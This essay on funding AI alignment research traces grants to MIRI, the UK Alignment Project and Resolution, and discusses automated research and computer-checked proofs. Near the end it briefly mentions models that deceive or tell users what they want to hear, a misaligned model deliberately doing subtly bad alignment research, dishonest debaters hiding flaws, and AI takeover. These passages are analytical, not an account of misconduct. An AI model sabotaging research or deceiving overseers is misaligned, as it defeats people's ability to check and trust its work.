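In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, put unusual effort into a decision about MIRI. The institute submitted five recent results from its Agent Foundations programme, in which researchers looked for mathematical principles that would apply to any system that pursues goals. Four of them concerned probabilities in mathematics. For example, the trillionth digit of pi is fixed, but someone who has not calculated it might sensibly give it a one-in-ten chance of being 7. MIRI wanted a general theory of assigning such probabilities.

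Advisers, including Amodei, read the papers in pairs, and the foundation paid eight outsiders for further opinions. One of its staff members spent about 100 hours studying the programme. Most reviewers thought the mathematics respectable but nothing special, though one paper impressed its outside reader. The advisers roughly estimated that a bright graduate student with no supervisor could have produced all the work in one to three years. They also doubted that solving MIRI's problems would do much for safety, especially if deep learning, the method behind today's models, led to world-changing AI within twenty years.

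MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. If that was right, the foundation could learn almost nothing from their reaction, but a group that had made no progress could have made the same prediction.

The foundation gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It wanted to allow for the chance that its own judgement was wrong, and to recognise MIRI for describing the alignment problem in detail when hardly anyone else was working on it.

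A year later, Open Philanthropy gave much more. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* (2017) explains that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of one of the five results, logical induction. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as if they were prices in a betting market. MIRI's researchers proved that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited losses could make unlimited profits from those prices.

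The new grant was $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the previous one. The foundation's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but the foundation now saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The earlier calculation used the same reasoning for a programme with a 5% chance of success. The reasoning is sound if the estimated chance is roughly right, but here a single review strongly influenced the estimate. When so few people are qualified to judge the research, the choice of reviewer can affect the funding decision as much as the quality of the work does.

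In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced a further $7.7 million over two years, then its largest grant. Together with what remained of the 2019 grant, this would cover about 60% of MIRI's budget. Including the two earlier grants, the total comes to $14.6 million.

By then MIRI had turned mainly to a project it began in 2017, which looked for a new way to build AI that people could align, without the usual training of neural networks. It kept most of this work private because it feared helping others build dangerous systems sooner. This made the research harder for outsiders to check, even as the grants grew.

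### Did MIRI's theory fail?

Eight months after the largest grant, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares wrote that he did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. A funder would want to know which, because another group might succeed with the same idea if the team was at fault, but nobody should try it again if the theory was wrong.

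The programme that reviewers had examined in 2016 was a different one, Agent Foundations. Nobody refuted it, and MIRI continued it on a small scale until 2024. Abram Demski (2024), a member of the team, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had closed the team. MIRI did so mainly because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it made policy and public communication its priorities (MIRI, 2024). In a poll of most of its researchers in late 2023, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. By that estimate, a theory that took longer to develop would probably arrive too late.

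With a discount rate, the gravity theory would be worth somewhat less if it took fifty years instead of forty. An alignment theory also has a deadline, and it might be worth nothing if it arrives after the systems it was meant for. People who want to keep funding alignment theory can reply that nobody knows the deadline and that governments could postpone it by slowing AI development, as MIRI now asks them to do.

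One of MIRI's own staff disagreed with its pessimism, arguing that research was still where the institute could contribute most over the medium and long term. A commenter thought that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter gave the example of physicists who spent decades searching for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. If so, slow progress may show only that the field needs people who think differently. But theorists could give this explanation for any unsuccessful programme, so a funder should ask what would count against it.

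In comments on a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee giving a personal view called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk" and said that a later, more ambitious research push had produced essentially nothing. Asked how MIRI could tell which projects had succeeded, the employee pointed to the amount of good research and to how many of the ideas other people now use when they discuss agency. Both are proxies, like citation counts. The employee also wrote that donors who want to buy a clearly specified product should send less of their money to MIRI.

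Theory of this kind can be judged to some extent. The advisers in 2016 struggled to say how good the mathematics was, but they named the circumstances in which it would probably not help. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, and Agent Foundations has had little visible effect on how companies train them. Reviewers may be better at judging whether a theory will apply to the systems people build than at judging how deep it is. A funder could ask theorists to say what kinds of system their results would cover, and stop paying if developers build other kinds.

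### The Alignment Project and Resolution

The UK's Alignment Project is a more recent attempt to fund theory and experiments together. AISI started it in July 2025 with governments, charities and companies as partners. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The partners raised total funding to £27 million, an average of £450,000 a project.

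UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. Testability is not one of them, but an actionable proposal needs "clear, tangible outputs". AISI normally pays monthly in arrears and requires reports on agreed milestones, so it checks progress very often. A theorist can pass these checks if a proof, or a clear account of why a proof attempt failed, counts as a milestone. Someone like Alice, who spent months learning why her problem was hard, would have to persuade AISI to include that kind of milestone in the agreement.

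Applying also took fairly little work. Applicants first wrote at most 500 words on the problem and 500 on what they would deliver. Only shortlisted applicants wrote full proposals, with four weeks of help from an AISI researcher who was not on the judging panel.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* orders its topics roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. The theoretical work includes computational complexity, the study of how much computing different problems need. This can show whether a weak judge could ever check a stronger system's answers. In one funded project that combines theory and experiment, Eva Silverstein, a string theorist, and Surya Ganguli are studying a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. They will test whether it works at a meaningful scale and whether it helps people steer a model towards better behaviour.

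OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that foundational and "uncorrelated" work will be especially important if current methods stop working as models grow. This is the usual argument for funding a portfolio of approaches, and it is stronger coming from a company whose own researchers mostly rely on current methods.

In February 2026 the UK government promised in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second funding round would open that summer. By August applications were still closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had planned to apply for ten years of theoretical work would have had to seek funding elsewhere.

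In early 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for work in 21 research areas through its *Request for Proposals: Technical AI Safety Research*. Most of the areas involved experiments on existing models, but the list also included theoretical work on why training favours some solutions over others, and new long-shot approaches to aligning superintelligence.

The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since made a much larger grant for theory. In June 2026, Irving and others from AISI's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies pure mathematics to neural networks, to start an organisation called Resolution. A month later, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported that the grant had taken six weeks to arrange. The foundation's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to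 Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). It is about eleven times the total of the four grants to MIRI.

Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Those conditions are easy to check, but meeting them would not show that the research was going well. In six weeks, the foundation probably could not have written a better condition about results, and perhaps nobody could have. It was betting on people with strong records, much as HHMI does, and on their claim that AI has changed how fast theorists can work.

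### What automation does to the price of research

Suppose an idea costs $10,000 to develop and try out, and an expert charges $1,000 to check the result. If AI agents reduce the first cost to $100, the total falls from $11,000 to $1,100, and checking rises from 9% of the total to 91%. If software can also check the result for $10, the total falls to $110. The same budget then buys a hundred times as much research as before where software can check the results, but only ten times as much where experts must.

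AI agents can already do useful alignment research when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set agents at Anthropic to work on ten failures in small open models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people already knew how to measure these failures, and the models were much smaller than the ones that worry Soares.

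Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would score 50%, and with 92 pairs luck typically moves a score by about five points, so the best model was not far above what a lucky guesser might get. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models three months later, in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). They scored around chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

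The human score is also some way below 100%. Experts often disagree about which proposal is better, and nobody knows how often the majority is right. A model that matched them perfectly would have learned their opinions, including any mistakes they share.

Poor judgement wastes more money when proposals are easy to generate. Suppose AI agents generate 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are good. A judge who correctly assesses 60% of the good proposals and 60% of the bad ones would pass 30 good proposals and 380 bad ones, so only 7% of those passed would be good. At 77% accuracy, the share would be 15%. In both cases, most of the money spent on following up proposals would go to bad ones.

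In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical work, which learns from experiments on AI systems, from conceptual work, which people have to judge mainly by argument. He expects empirical work to be easier to automate safely because people can evaluate it better, and he hopes it can then help people trust AI with conceptual work. He also worries that a misaligned model might deliberately do bad research. People can guard against this somewhat by repeating experiments, but they might not notice a subtly misleading argument.

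### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Resolution thinks theory can provide some of the missing checks. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when people have to decide which automated research is promising. Mathematics is the best place to look for support. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

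People can trust such a proof without reading its 17 million lines, because Lean checks them. People still have to check that the final statement, with its definitions, really is the Riemann hypothesis. They don't have to test anything against the physical world, because the hypothesis is only about numbers.

A theorem about AI safety shows that a system will behave well if certain assumptions hold. Lean, a proof checker, can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real neural network. If specialists think there is a 30% chance that they do, then even with a perfect proof there is only a 30% chance that the guarantee applies. An experiment testing the assumptions might change that estimate a lot, whereas checking the proof again would not.

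For example, suppose a theorist studying debate assumes that whenever an argument contains a flaw, the opposing debater can find it. The theorist can then fairly easily prove that an honest debater can always expose a false argument, and the proof would pass every check in Lean. But the assumption failed when Beth Barnes ran debates between people at OpenAI, using physics problems that the judge had not seen. Some debaters won with long, complicated arguments containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake, and the dishonest one could ask why nobody had found it. Theorists have since described the problem mathematically, but Irving says that they have no good solution.

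Resolution's founders accept this limit. They hope to prove that some training methods make unsafe behaviour tolerably unlikely, given enough training and data. They do not expect to prove it for neural networks, and a guarantee about the long run might be of little use for the amount of training a company can afford. They describe their future proofs as "toy" and think an experiment could always add confidence. They want both proofs and experiments because the two catch different mistakes. This is a good reason, and it is more modest than the line about a thousand experiments.

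### Where should the human money go?

One answer is that funders should pay people to do work that machines cannot check. If agents can fix measurable failures for a hundredth of the old price, an experienced researcher adds little by competing with them. That researcher would do more good deciding which assumptions are realistic or looking for dangers that nobody has thought to measure. Without such people, the streetlight effect (the tendency to study what is easy to measure) could also get worse, since agents will make a great deal of visible progress on whatever can be scored.

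But a lower price can also be a reason to buy more. Suppose a funder divides its budget equally between checkable and uncheckable research, and the value of each rises with the square root of the amount it buys. If checkable research becomes ten times cheaper, its best share of the budget rises from 50% to 91%. But if half the budget was already buying all the checkable research anyone needed, its share should fall to 5%. Whether the share should rise or fall therefore depends on how quickly the funder runs out of measurable problems worth solving. Fixing ten known failures in small models may soon add little, whereas nobody is close to running out of assumptions to test.

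The other answer is that funders should pay people to make more of the research checkable. Researchers could turn a vague worry into a precise conjecture, define a failure well enough for an agent to work on it, or design an experiment that tests a theorem's assumptions. Each success would let machines take over work that only people could do before. The danger is that researchers will formalise the easiest parts, and the rest will receive less attention because it has no score.

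In practice, many of the same people would get the money. Resolution's founders observe that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and no machine can yet check whether someone has chosen well. A funder who wants more checkable research therefore has to start by funding judgement it cannot check. Trying to make research checkable seems the better use of most of the money for human researchers, because even partial success gives others something to test, as Barnes's failed debates did. Some of that money should still go to people working on questions that may never become checkable in time, such as what a system would do with a real chance to take over. For those questions, a funder could pay rival groups to challenge one another's assumptions, and choose some reviewers who did not learn the subject from the people they are judging.
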